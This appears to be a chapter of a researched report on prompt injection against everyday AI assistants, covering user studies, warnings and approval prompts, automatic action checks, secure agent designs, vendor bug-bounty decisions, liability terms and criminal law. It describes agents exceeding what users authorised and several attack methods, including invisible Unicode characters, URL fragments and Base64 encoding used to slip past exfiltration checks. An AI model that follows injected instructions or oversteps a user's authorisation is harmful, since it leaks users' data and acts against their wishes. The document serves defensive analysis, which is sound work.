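An injected instruction is meant for the assistant. The user may be unable to see it, and even a visible one can look like normal work. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes emails that claim an authorisation the user never gave, without telltale phrases such as "ignore all instructions". A filter that examines only the email cannot determine whether the claim is true, because that depends on what the user has asked the assistant to do. The user knows what they asked for and might recognise the false claim at once, but people often hand their email to an assistant because they don't want to read it all.

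The user's part in the attack is also ordinary. Employees can follow a rule against clicking on unexpected links and still do their jobs, but a rule against asking an assistant for summaries would defeat the purpose of having one. The victim of EchoLeak only had to ask Copilot a normal work question, and a successful covert attack leaves nothing in the answer to make anyone suspicious.

Li and colleagues studied 303 people working with compromised assistants, and argue that delegating a task also changes how people think. Someone who receives an unexpected email may ask whether it is safe, while someone who has given an assistant a job mostly asks whether it is done. When the only protection was a general notice at the start, just 8.6% of participants noticed anything odd. Technical experts did no better than others (6.8% against 9.6%).

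Li and colleagues suggest training people with simulated attacks. The idea is reasonable, but their evidence is that participants said they would be more careful afterwards. In the same study, people who had said beforehand that they often checked an AI's work noticed attacks about as rarely as those who said they seldom did (8.3% against 8.2%). A trial would have to measure what people do after the training, preferably weeks later and with a kind of attack they have not practised on.

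An injected instruction is most like phishing when it leads to an ordinary trick on the user. The false account warning in ChatGPhish worked only if someone clicked a link, and a person trained to distrust such warnings might not have clicked, even though the warning appeared in ChatGPT's own window.

Embedded training prevented few clicks on emails that people could examine, so similar lessons probably wouldn't work better against instructions they cannot see. This evidence comes from a different kind of attack, though, and a well-designed trial could prove the prediction wrong.

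### What training could still change

Training may be more useful for decisions that don't require people to spot an attack, such as which accounts to connect to an assistant. Someone who disconnects their mailbox before researching a topic on the web limits what an injected instruction can reach, however well hidden it is. People can make this choice in advance, when they aren't hurrying through an inbox. That matters because the employees in the Swiss study already knew the rules about phishing and mainly lacked attention. Employers can also make the choice for them through sensible default settings. Given the influence of workplace rules in the survey by Grosse and Ebert, these might achieve more than a lesson about permissions.

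Training could also teach people what to report. An employee who sees an account warning in a summary, or an action they never requested, may think the AI has just made another mistake and not realise that this is a security problem. If they report it, the security team can look for the same email or document elsewhere in the company. The quick reports in the 2021 company study show how valuable a few alert people can be. But nobody can report an attack that leaves no visible sign, so reporting would help mostly with clumsy attacks and with clever ones that occasionally go wrong.

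A simple habit may help most with payment requests. Before paying an invoice with new bank details, a clerk can call the supplier on a number the company already has, since an attacker could have supplied any number in the email or the assistant's summary. The call would expose the fraud whether the false details came from a phishing email, a forged thread or a summary, even if the clerk knows nothing about prompt injection. A company can also build this check into its payment software and require a second person to confirm any change of bank details, so that a busy clerk cannot skip it.

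## Warnings and approval prompts: the experiment with 1,053 testers

People have to remember security training until they need it, whereas a message on the screen can reach them while they are using the assistant. AI products rely on three kinds of message:

- **General notice:** a standing line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". It asks the user to be a little doubtful about everything, without saying what is wrong.
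- **Content warning:** a flag on a particular email, page or answer that looks suspicious. It asks the user to examine that item before relying on it.
- **Approval prompt:** a question about a particular action, such as sending a file. It asks the user to allow or refuse the action, and the assistant waits for the answer.

Only the approval prompt blocks the action until the user approves it. A notice or a warning relies on the user to step in, and a warning can come too late, as it did with Manus.

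### Do notices and warnings work?

A warning that never changes gives people little to act on. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students received diagnostic feedback attributed to ChatGPT. The paper reports that standard warnings that the AI could be wrong made no meaningful difference to what the students did. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) identifies the warning as the familiar "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The students already gave the advice less weight than people usually give advice, so there may have been little for the warning to change.

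Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate short texts that had a disclaimer in various places or none. The placement made no significant difference to how much people felt the disclaimer had influenced them, and some took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits. This evidence is weak because it's unclear what the ratings measured. People who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, not far below the 3.40 from those who had seen one in bold.

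Li and colleagues found that only 8.6% of participants detected an attack after a general notice. The share rose to 20% with a small warning beside every answer, and to 25% with an alert that interrupted the user when an answer looked suspicious. The alert worked best when the answer was easy to check. It raised the share from 6.3% to 40% when the assistant was writing a cover letter, but only from 9.3% to 15% when the assistant was handling email. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

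Three quarters of people missed the attack even with the alert. Those who missed it after seeing either of the stronger warnings often said they trusted the assistant more than before. One person said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety".

Research on older software suggests that the design of warnings and prompts matters a great deal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of this research. Studies from 2010 and 2012 found that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate, and that few read or understand the permission screens when installing software. Research from 2013 found that the effectiveness of browser warnings depended strongly on their design. A browser can show its warning in place of the dangerous page, so the user has to make an effort to ignore it. Lain and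 colleagues' phishing warnings, which cut clicks by about two thirds, also appeared where people had to decide.

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested content warnings in everyday chatbot use. Their browser extension used a second AI model to check each answer from ChatGPT or Claude. If the model found a problem, such as overconfidence or possibly made-up information, the extension displayed a label below the answer. The 45 participants used the extension for two weeks, with the labels hidden during the first week.

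Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants said the extension had made them more aware of potential harms, and participants rated about two thirds of the labels they judged as helpful. Their behaviour changed much less. They challenged or checked 10.8% of flagged answers in their next message when the labels were visible and 8.7% when they were hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. The extension flagged about 44% of all answers, too many for anyone to reasonably follow up. Some participants also felt more comfortable trusting unlabelled answers.

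The labels did not cover prompt injection. A similar tool might catch a false account notice like the one in ChatGPhish, but when an attack succeeds covertly, the answer contains nothing for the second model to flag.

### The swapped command

Claude Code used to ask users for approval before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a separate AI model checks Claude's actions and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment.

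A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a prepared test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the prompt's text had changed.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused their command. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six commands that the check would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943.

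About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, where people stop reading requests after answering many of them. But Anthropic does not say whether the timing of the swap was random, and the people who got through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on.

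Real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of these commands are probably safe, so approving them is usually the right decision. But according to Anthropic, 62% of users have either switched to a mode without prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. The "don't ask again" option also let the upload program in Schmotz and colleagues' experiment run without another prompt.

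*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 80 of them, the software had approved the agent's actions automatically, sometimes because the user was tired of answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains.

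Users are much more critical when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of these plans. A plan covers many steps and describes them in terms of what the user wants to achieve. The contrast suggests that people think about a question when it is rare and concerns something they care about. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't show that they would spot a malicious step.

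### Fewer questions or better ones

Showing fewer prompts may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

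People who decided on all 18 actions approved 40% of the seven overreaching actions. In another group, an automatic check handled the safer actions and cut the prompts to ten, but people still approved 46%. A third group set their own rules in advance. They mostly chose to be asked each time, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Some of them joined later without random assignment, so the comparison with the other groups is less certain. The assistant's extra actions were also often plausibly helpful, and nobody's real money or messages were at stake.

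Hossain and colleagues looked at what an approval prompt should contain. In their main example, a user tells an assistant to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An instruction injected into a supplier's note makes the assistant copy the full invoice data into a report, and the assistant then asks to send that report to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a prompt that describes only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

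The researchers showed 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
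| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The most detailed prompt cut unsafe approvals by more than half, though the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. People took twice as long with it as with the short description and still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Ordinary users would probably do worse, because dangerous requests are rare in daily work and few people will spend half a minute on each of dozens of prompts. A prompt like this makes most sense for a handful of important actions.

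### How far Anthropic's result goes

Anthropic was defending a decision to stop asking its users for approval, so it had an interest in showing that their approval was worth little. Its testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when a mistake could delete their own work.

The testers were also coders. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans, and many users of those apps have never written a program. These users may be better at judging requests they understand. In Yan's study, the people who decided on every action refused about 60% of the overreaching ones, far more than 13.6%. But they answered only 18 prompts, all in plain language, on subjects such as bank transactions and private messages.

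The researchers also chose a clearly dangerous command themselves instead of using one from an injection. An attacker would try to make the command look like part of the task, as Schmotz and colleagues did with their "backup" program. Such a disguise would probably lower the testers' score further, but it might also get past the automatic check more often.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but people in the two modes may have been doing different kinds of work.

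The experiment also compares the check with people who mostly click through prompts rather than read them. In Anthropic's earlier article, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user had authorised. Anthropic acknowledges there that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and says it should not replace such review on critical systems.

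### Testing the check against injected instructions

Auto mode has two defences against injections. One scans web pages, files and other outside text before Claude reads them, and warns Claude if something looks suspicious. The other checks Claude's actions before Claude takes them, using the user's messages and the planned action but not the outside text or Claude's explanations. Text on a web page therefore can't influence this check directly, and if the text misleads Claude, Claude's explanations can't influence the check either.

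Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test these defences. The company ran 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in Codex with a comparable automatic review.

This is a very good result for Claude, but it is little evidence of how much the check contributed. Even without permission checks, attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time, so there were almost no successful attacks for the check to prevent. The benefit of automatic review is clearer in the OpenAI results, where it reduced successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, without the safeguards built into the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had also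 released a new version of its automatic review by the time Anthropic published the results.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the check, and Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Overall, the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points. *Ajar* (2026) reports that researchers have since got actions past auto mode in other tests.

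The check relies on the user's messages to decide what the user has authorised, which may be the most important detail for carriers. If someone unknowingly pastes an injected instruction into a message, the check could mistake it for the user's own wish. The Trajectory Labs result doesn't settle whether this would happen, because its attacks reached the model through tools and web pages.

Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands and wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

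### Limiting the assistant instead of asking

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose ways to build an assistant like that. Their principle is that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs:

- **Action selector:** The model chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as showing customers their last order, and never reads the results.
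- **Plan then execute:** The model chooses all its steps before it reads any outside text. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, an instruction in the calendar can't add another step, but it can change what the email says.
- **Map-reduce:** Separate models, unable to do anything harmful, each read one file and return a very simple answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause a wrong answer about itself but can't affect how the other files are read.
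- **Dual LLM:** One model can use tools but never sees outside text, while another reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes information between them in a form the first model can use without reading it.
- **Code then execute:** The model writes a short program for the whole task, and the program then handles the outside text.
- **Context minimisation:** The software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into, say, a database query. An instruction the user pasted in by accident then can't influence the final answer.

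Several of these would have stopped attacks on ordinary users. When someone asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, for example, a plan made in advance would have included reading that page but not opening Gmail. The user would not have had to notice anything or answer a prompt.

These designs don't guarantee a correct answer. Hidden text in an email could still put a false invoice amount into a summary, as in Gibney's test. The designs also make the assistant less flexible. An assistant told to "deal with tonight's email" can hardly plan every step before reading the messages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation because they doubt that an assistant built on current language models can be both completely general and reliably safe.

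Hossain and colleagues tested a less restrictive approach. Their software records which data the assistant used to create each file, so it can detect when a harmless-looking report contains the full invoices. When the software blocked suspicious actions itself, one agent carried out an unsafe action in 5.0% of tests, down from 43.3%, and completed only slightly less legitimate work. In the invoice example, the assistant could still send the auditor a report with the totals.

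The five commercial products that Michael and Roesner (2026) examined in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* gave users less control than this. Most either asked for approval very often or relied on an automatic review that users could not easily inspect or adjust. Claude's chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though the user had chosen "Needs approval". ChatGPT's agent mode did not let users set permissions for its remote browser, where it freely opened Gmail.

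Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic research. None fully combined low effort for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgement. The researchers think this combination is technically possible.

Until such systems exist, providers could at least tie permissions more closely to the task. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends separating what an agent can do from what the user has asked it to do. A user who connects a mailbox so that an assistant can find an old receipt has not asked it to send anything. The software could therefore block sending for that task and show its approval prompt only when the user asks it to send an email.

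## Product flaw or user error: how companies class reports and write their terms

Companies often change a product only after a researcher reports a problem. The company then decides whether the report describes a security flaw. If it decides the report does not, the product may stay as it is, leaving users to avoid the attack themselves.

Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Each has a scope, the set of problems the company will consider. In Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, a security vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, while an "abuse risk" is a feature that can do unexpected damage if misused. Google considers abuse risks often inherent to a feature, so it generally prefers protecting the feature to switching it off. Prompt injection fits both descriptions, because an assistant has to read strangers' emails to summarise them,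 and reading them also exposes it to an attacker's instructions.

In October 2025 Google launched a separate bug bounty for its AI products. SecurityWeek reports top rewards of $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and $15,000 for attacks that extract sensitive data. *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* describes another category for lasting manipulation of an AI's environment "without significant user interaction". A calendar invitation that plants a false memory when the user asks about their schedule might qualify, but a prompt the user has to find, copy and paste might not.

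Google had earlier excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to break its own rules. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives as one reason that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session. That makes sense when the user wrote the jailbreak, but when a user unknowingly passes on an attacker's instructions, the attack also takes place in the user's own session and the user is the victim. Google also found it hard to tell jailbreaks apart when deciding who had reported one first, and the same is true of injections because attackers can reword them endlessly.

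A company may also fix a flaw without paying for the report. Willison describes how Ayush Paul got Claude to leak a user's name, home city and employer by leading it through a series of links. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem itself, but it has since fixed the flaw.

### What a click does to a severity score

Companies commonly rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains the system. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), which introduced version 4.0, uses "Base" measures for qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and in every setting. One of these measures is user interaction, or whether the attack needs the victim to do something.

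The previous version, 3.1, rated user interaction as either "none" or "required". Its formula estimates how easy an attack is by multiplying several numbers, and the one for user interaction is 0.85 if the attack needs none and 0.62 if it needs some. For example, an easy remote attack that requires no login and exposes all of a system's data but changes nothing scores 7.5 ("high") if the victim does nothing and 6.5 ("medium") if the victim has to click.

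CVSS version 4.0 divides "required" user interaction into passive and active. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming* gives a routine login as an example of passive interaction and disabling a security feature as an example of active. Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity* explains that interaction is passive if even a savvy user could not spot and avoid the danger. Training can help with active interaction, such as enabling macros (small programs) in a document.

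The distinction between passive and active user interaction helps in judging claims of user error. Asking Copilot a normal work question, as EchoLeak's victim did, is passive at most. Pasting a borrowed prompt looks active, because the user deliberately gives the assistant the attacker's text. Careful scorers could disagree about the Reprompt link, because the user chose to click but had no reason to expect that a link to the real Copilot website would start a search of their data.

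A company may still fix a flaw that requires a user to click, even though the required click lowers its severity score. Microsoft fixed all three of Varonis' one-click attacks on Copilot and rated SearchLeak critical.

### Google and the invisible characters

In September 2025 the security company FireTail reported that outsiders could hide instructions for Gemini in characters people cannot see, a trick called ASCII smuggling. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes "tag" characters that correspond to ordinary letters but usually display as nothing. A product review or meeting title can therefore look harmless while the model reads extra text.

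FireTail reported an ASCII smuggling attack on Gemini to Google on 18 September and went public after Google said it would take no action, according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*. Google said the attack "can only result in social engineering", according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. In other words, the attack harms someone only if it deceives them. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) interpreted the refusal as leaving responsibility with the end user.

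The researcher vict0ni argued in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* that Gemini's access to Google Workspace made the problem serious. People trust Gemini to read their email and calendar, so they can mistake a false detail in a stranger's invitation for a fact about their own day.

Google is right that a person still has to believe the false detail. But the target of a phishing email can at least examine it, whereas here the user cannot see the attacker's text. The problem appears easy to reduce. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude seemed to remove the characters, while Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable like Gemini. Hardly anything needs these characters apart from a few flag emojis, so removing them would barely affect users. It is unclear whether Google has since changed its position.

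Google does fix some injections. In April 2025 Tenable reported that an injected instruction could make Gemini send a user's saved information and location to an outsider through its browsing tool. According to Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, Google now prevents this. Google also accepted the report on malicious calendar invitations, which could make Gemini operate home devices. Google seems to treat an injection as a flaw when the assistant leaks data or takes an action, and as social engineering when the assistant only misinforms the user.

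### One attack and three decisions

*HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025) described an attack that worked on three companies' products and drew a different response from each. The attack hides an instruction in the fragment of a web address, the part after a # sign, which normally does things like take the reader to a particular heading. The browser doesn't send the fragment to the website, so the site's owner cannot see the instruction or filter it out. But some AI browsers gave their assistants the whole address, including the fragment.

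The victim clicks a link to a genuine website, such as their bank's, and then asks the browser's assistant about the page. The assistant's answer might include a false security warning with the attacker's phone number. The trick did not work on Claude for Chrome or OpenAI's Atlas.

| | Gemini in Chrome | Copilot in Edge | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect in the tests | False text, with many links redirected to a Google search | False text, with a confirmation before a link opened | False text, and personal data sent to an outside server |
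| First report | 23 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 30 July 2025 |
| Company's decision | "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" | Confirmed as an issue | "Not Applicable", later critical |
| Status on 25 November 2025 | Open | Fixed | Fixed |

Comet's higher rating makes sense because only Comet sent data out. The difference between Google's and Microsoft's responses is harder to explain. Their assistants behaved similarly, and both products had something that made the false links less dangerous. Yet Microsoft fixed the problem, while Google's abuse programme rated it low severity and closed the report. Whether a company counts something as a flaw can therefore depend as much on its policy as on what the attack does.

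Google's distinction between loopholes and abuse risks may explain its decision, because an assistant that reads a page's address is working as Google designed it to. Microsoft told Simonovich that it investigates each new variant of prompt injection separately and had also looked for similar attacks.

Simonovich replies that HashJack depends on two weaknesses: models follow injected instructions, and browser makers chose to include fragments in what the assistant reads. This is a good argument, because a company can reverse that choice even if its model still follows injected instructions. Simonovich's employer, Cato Networks, sells network security and used demonstration sites, and its report names no victims. But two of the three companies judged the problem worth fixing.

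A company that accepts a report may still be unable to fix the whole problem. Håkon Måløy found that instructions hidden in one document could make Copilot for Word copy them into the next document, and from there into later ones. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before he published. According to Willison, in July 2026 Microsoft still had no protection that covered the full class of attack.

### Perplexity's "simple prompt injection"

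LayerX reported CometJacking, a one-click attack on Comet, to Perplexity on 27 August 2025. The link opened the assistant with a prompt to collect the user's emails or calendar entries and send them to the researchers' server. A parameter in the link made the assistant consult its memory instead of searching the web. Perplexity had checks against sending out sensitive data, but they missed data disguised with Base64 encoding.

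LayerX sent a second report about the data theft the next day. Perplexity rejected both reports. BleepingComputer's *CommetJacking attack tricks Comet browser into stealing emails* quotes Perplexity's security team as calling the attack "a simple prompt injection, which is not leading to any impact".

This is the weakest of the companies' explanations. A simple attack can still do harm, and LayerX had demonstrated the theft of emails and calendar entries. Perplexity had also built the checks that LayerX got past, so it evidently thought such leaks were worth preventing. LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, told Security Boulevard that a single web address had been enough to reach applications connected to Comet (*Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity*, 2025). The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, sees the attack as a reason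 to think that AIs are not ready to be personal assistants.

The rejection may have been a mistake in handling the report rather than a considered policy. Bugcrowd, acting for Perplexity, also closed HashJack as "Not Applicable". It reopened the case two days later after receiving more examples, then did nothing for seven weeks. Perplexity eventually admitted mishandling the report and rated the flaw critical. OpenAI's changing labels for ChatGPhish suggest a similar problem. A first rejection is therefore poor evidence that an attack is harmless, and researchers sometimes have to prove the harm more than once.

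Valasys Media mentions a patch for CometJacking after the first rejection, but LayerX's account lists none, so Perplexity may or may not have fixed this attack.

### "Solely responsible"

A company can accept a report, fix the flaw and still leave customers to pay for any damage. Under Meta's Commercial Terms, in force since 30 October 2026, business customers are "solely responsible" for what its AI features do and accept "any and all risks" of using them. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes the clause and explains that a business accepts the terms by continuing to use Meta's products commercially. The terms cover Facebook business pages, advertising accounts and WhatsApp Business, but not purely personal profiles.

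Meta's separate terms for its AI business agents require a business that uses an agent to cover Meta's losses and legal costs if someone brings a claim over that use. Suppose a shop's WhatsApp agent follows an injected instruction in a message and sends one customer's details to another. The shop could face the complaint and also have to pay for Meta's defence.

A lawyer might argue that the "solely responsible" clause doesn't cover an outsider's attack because it follows a sentence about AI making mistakes, but the words "any and all risks" make that argument difficult. National Law Review's main objection is that Meta builds and controls the model, while the customer has the least insight into how it behaves. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that providers are pushing responsibility onto customers just as American lawmakers consider placing more of it on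 the companies that build and run agents.

Other companies have written similar clauses. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* describes how Docker, which makes tools for programmers, disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does, foreseeable or not. The bank JPMorgan Chase holds customers responsible for an agent they use on its website even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". Splunk, a data analysis company, accepts more of the risk, including liability for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence. PromptArmor sells a service that tracks changes to such terms, so it benefits from customers' alarm, but the clauses it quotes are clear enough.

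These clauses also have limits. PYMNTS quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's view that a contract between two businesses doesn't bind consumers or regulators. Large customers may also be able to negotiate, and Reworked reports a recommendation that they ask providers to disclose known problems and tell them about new ones. For prompt injection, this could be more useful than a promise of accuracy, because a company that knew about a flaw could disconnect its mailboxes from the assistant until the provider fixed it.

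### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms and advice

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are less sweeping than Meta's but still leave most of the risk with the business customer. Customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts and for deciding when a person should review the output. For most claims, neither side owes the other more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and lost data and profits are excluded. For products still in testing, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the limit at $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is less.

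The definition of "Inputs" in Anthropic's commercial terms may matter most to carriers. It covers everything the customer or its users submit, apparently including a file with an outsider's hidden instruction. The customer must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to those inputs, and the 12-month limit doesn't apply to that duty. If such a file led Claude to harm someone else, the customer might have to pay for text it neither wrote nor saw. Anthropic was probably thinking of more ordinary problems, such as customers uploading material they have no right to use. But the definition doesn't separate what users write from what they pass along, and neither does an assistant that treats everything in the user's turn as the user's own words.

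Consumer terms are less explicit. The Loyal Agents project, which wants providers to accept duties of loyalty and care, found that all four consumer products it surveyed implicitly placed risk on the user. Paying for a subscription made little difference. Anthropic makes consumers responsible for all activity under their accounts, while OpenAI's terms from January 2026 make them bear the risk of relying on ChatGPT's answers. Microsoft goes further with the consumer version of Copilot. *Microsoft Wrote the Perfect Confession*, by margiovanni, quotes terms from October 2025 under which Copilot is solely for entertainment, even though people can connect it to their email and calendar.

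The two companies give users different safety advice, and Anthropic puts more weight on checking. It requires business customers to warn their users not to rely on factual claims without verifying them, and it advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on critical systems. Checking would catch a false invoice amount, but not an attack that succeeds covertly.

Lockdown Mode, a setting that OpenAI was rolling out to free and paid personal accounts by mid-2026, restricts the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page, which Willison quotes, that an injection in an uploaded file or a stored copy of a web page could still distort an answer. The setting is more useful than telling people to be careful, because it works even if they notice nothing. But the people who most need it may never have heard of prompt injection, and so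 have no reason to look for it.

### How far user error explains the attacks

Providers have a reasonable case. Nobody knows how to make a language model immune to injected instructions, so a company that treated every successful wording of an attack as a separate flaw would never finish listing them. Users also make choices the provider can't make for them, such as whether to trust a file's author and whether a task needs access to their email. Someone who connects every account for convenience has accepted some risk.

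Critics answer that the user was using the product as intended. A company that puts a summary button in its browser can hardly blame users for summarising pages. The experiments described earlier also show that people miss attacks even when warned, and when the instructions are in hidden text, users cannot see them.

Many of the known fixes changed ordinary software rather than the model, which also weakens the argument that no model can be immune. Developers can remove invisible characters, leave out URL fragments, wait for the user to send a prompt that a link has filled in, or block images from unknown servers. The argument is stronger for misleading summaries, which such changes often cannot prevent.

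The case for user error is weakest for email. In EchoLeak, the only relevant choice was to let Copilot read the mailbox, and at work the employer usually makes it. Users of a personal assistant have more control over what it connects to, but they can't fix an email assistant that cannot safely read email from strangers by being careful.

Who is to blame for an attack through a link depends on what the product does after the user clicks. Checking the domain would not have helped against Reprompt or HashJack, because both used genuine websites. If the assistant runs the link's prompt at once, the provider has removed the user's only chance to read it. If the assistant displays the full prompt and waits, a user who sends it without reading it bears some of the blame.

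When an attacker hides instructions in a file, relying on the assistant's answer is a different matter from losing data. A lawyer who files a response based only on an AI summary of the other side's motion has neglected a professional duty, whether or not the motion contains hidden white text. But that duty doesn't include finding three-point type, and reading the motion wouldn't stop hidden instructions from making the assistant search the lawyer's other files. People who install a stranger's skill bear more of the blame, though few of them could judge whether a long one containing several programs is safe.

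A provider's argument for user error is strongest when the user pasted the prompt, because the user can read the text in the message box and the assistant cannot tell who wrote it. Someone who pastes an unreadable prompt from a website into a chat full of personal details has ignored a visible warning. It is harder to blame someone who copied a paragraph and didn't notice that the website had added a sentence. In both cases, the provider still decides whether the assistant can send the data out. Mistral closed that route in LeChat within four days, and didn't have to decide whether users were at fault to do so.

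## What courts and lawmakers have said about the author, the user and the provider

No court appears to have decided a claim for a loss caused by a user passing an injected instruction to an assistant. The judges in Connecticut and Parauapebas punished people for hiding text in court filings, but did not have to decide who should pay for any damage. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, June 2026) called the broader question of liability for AI agents "wide open". For now, lawyers have to work with general laws on computer crime, defective products and negligence, which lawmakers did not write with prompt injection in mind.

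### The author: which crimes could apply

In November 2026 Marius Peter, a judge at the Court of Appeal in Alba Iulia, Romania, analysed the content author's position in criminal law. Adevărul's *Când inteligența artificială este păcălită* summarises his article. Peter argues that prompt injection is a technique, not a crime in itself, so a prosecutor has to establish what the assistant did and then find an existing offence that fits.

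Most of the possible offences Peter mentions have counterparts in the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, a treaty that Romania, the United States and many other countries have joined. The descriptions below follow the convention, except for unauthorised transfer, which is a separate offence in Romania.

| Offence | What the author must have brought about | Attack that might qualify |
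|---|---|---|
| Illegal access | Entry into a computer system without the right to enter it | An assistant opens a mailbox to fetch a login code |
| Data interference | Deletion, damage or alteration of data | An assistant deletes the user's files |
| Unauthorised transfer | Removal of data from a system | An assistant sends private email to an outsider |
| Computer fraud | A loss of property, through data entry or interference with a system, for dishonest gain | An assistant pays money into the attacker's account |
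| Computer forgery | False data meant to pass as genuine for legal purposes | An assistant alters an electronic contract |

Making an AI assistant give a bad answer is usually not enough for a computer crime. Peter distinguishes an inaccurate summary from the deletion of database records, and says that generating false text is not automatically computer forgery. A financial loss alone doesn't prove computer fraud either. The hidden prompts in manuscripts and résumés may therefore be dishonest without being computer crimes.

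The prosecutor must also show who wrote the instruction, what that person intended, and that the instruction caused the assistant's action, each of which can be difficult. The owner of a website may not have written a comment on it, and a lawyer who files a document may not know about its hidden text. Assistants also make mistakes without any attack, so finding a suspicious web page doesn't prove that it caused an assistant to delete a folder. Peter warns that showing that an attack is possible doesn't prove that it happened in a particular case. The evidence he considers decisive includes the document, the history of the conversation, the assistant's permissions and a record of its actions. Much of this will be on the provider's servers, where neither the user nor the police can see it without the provider's help.

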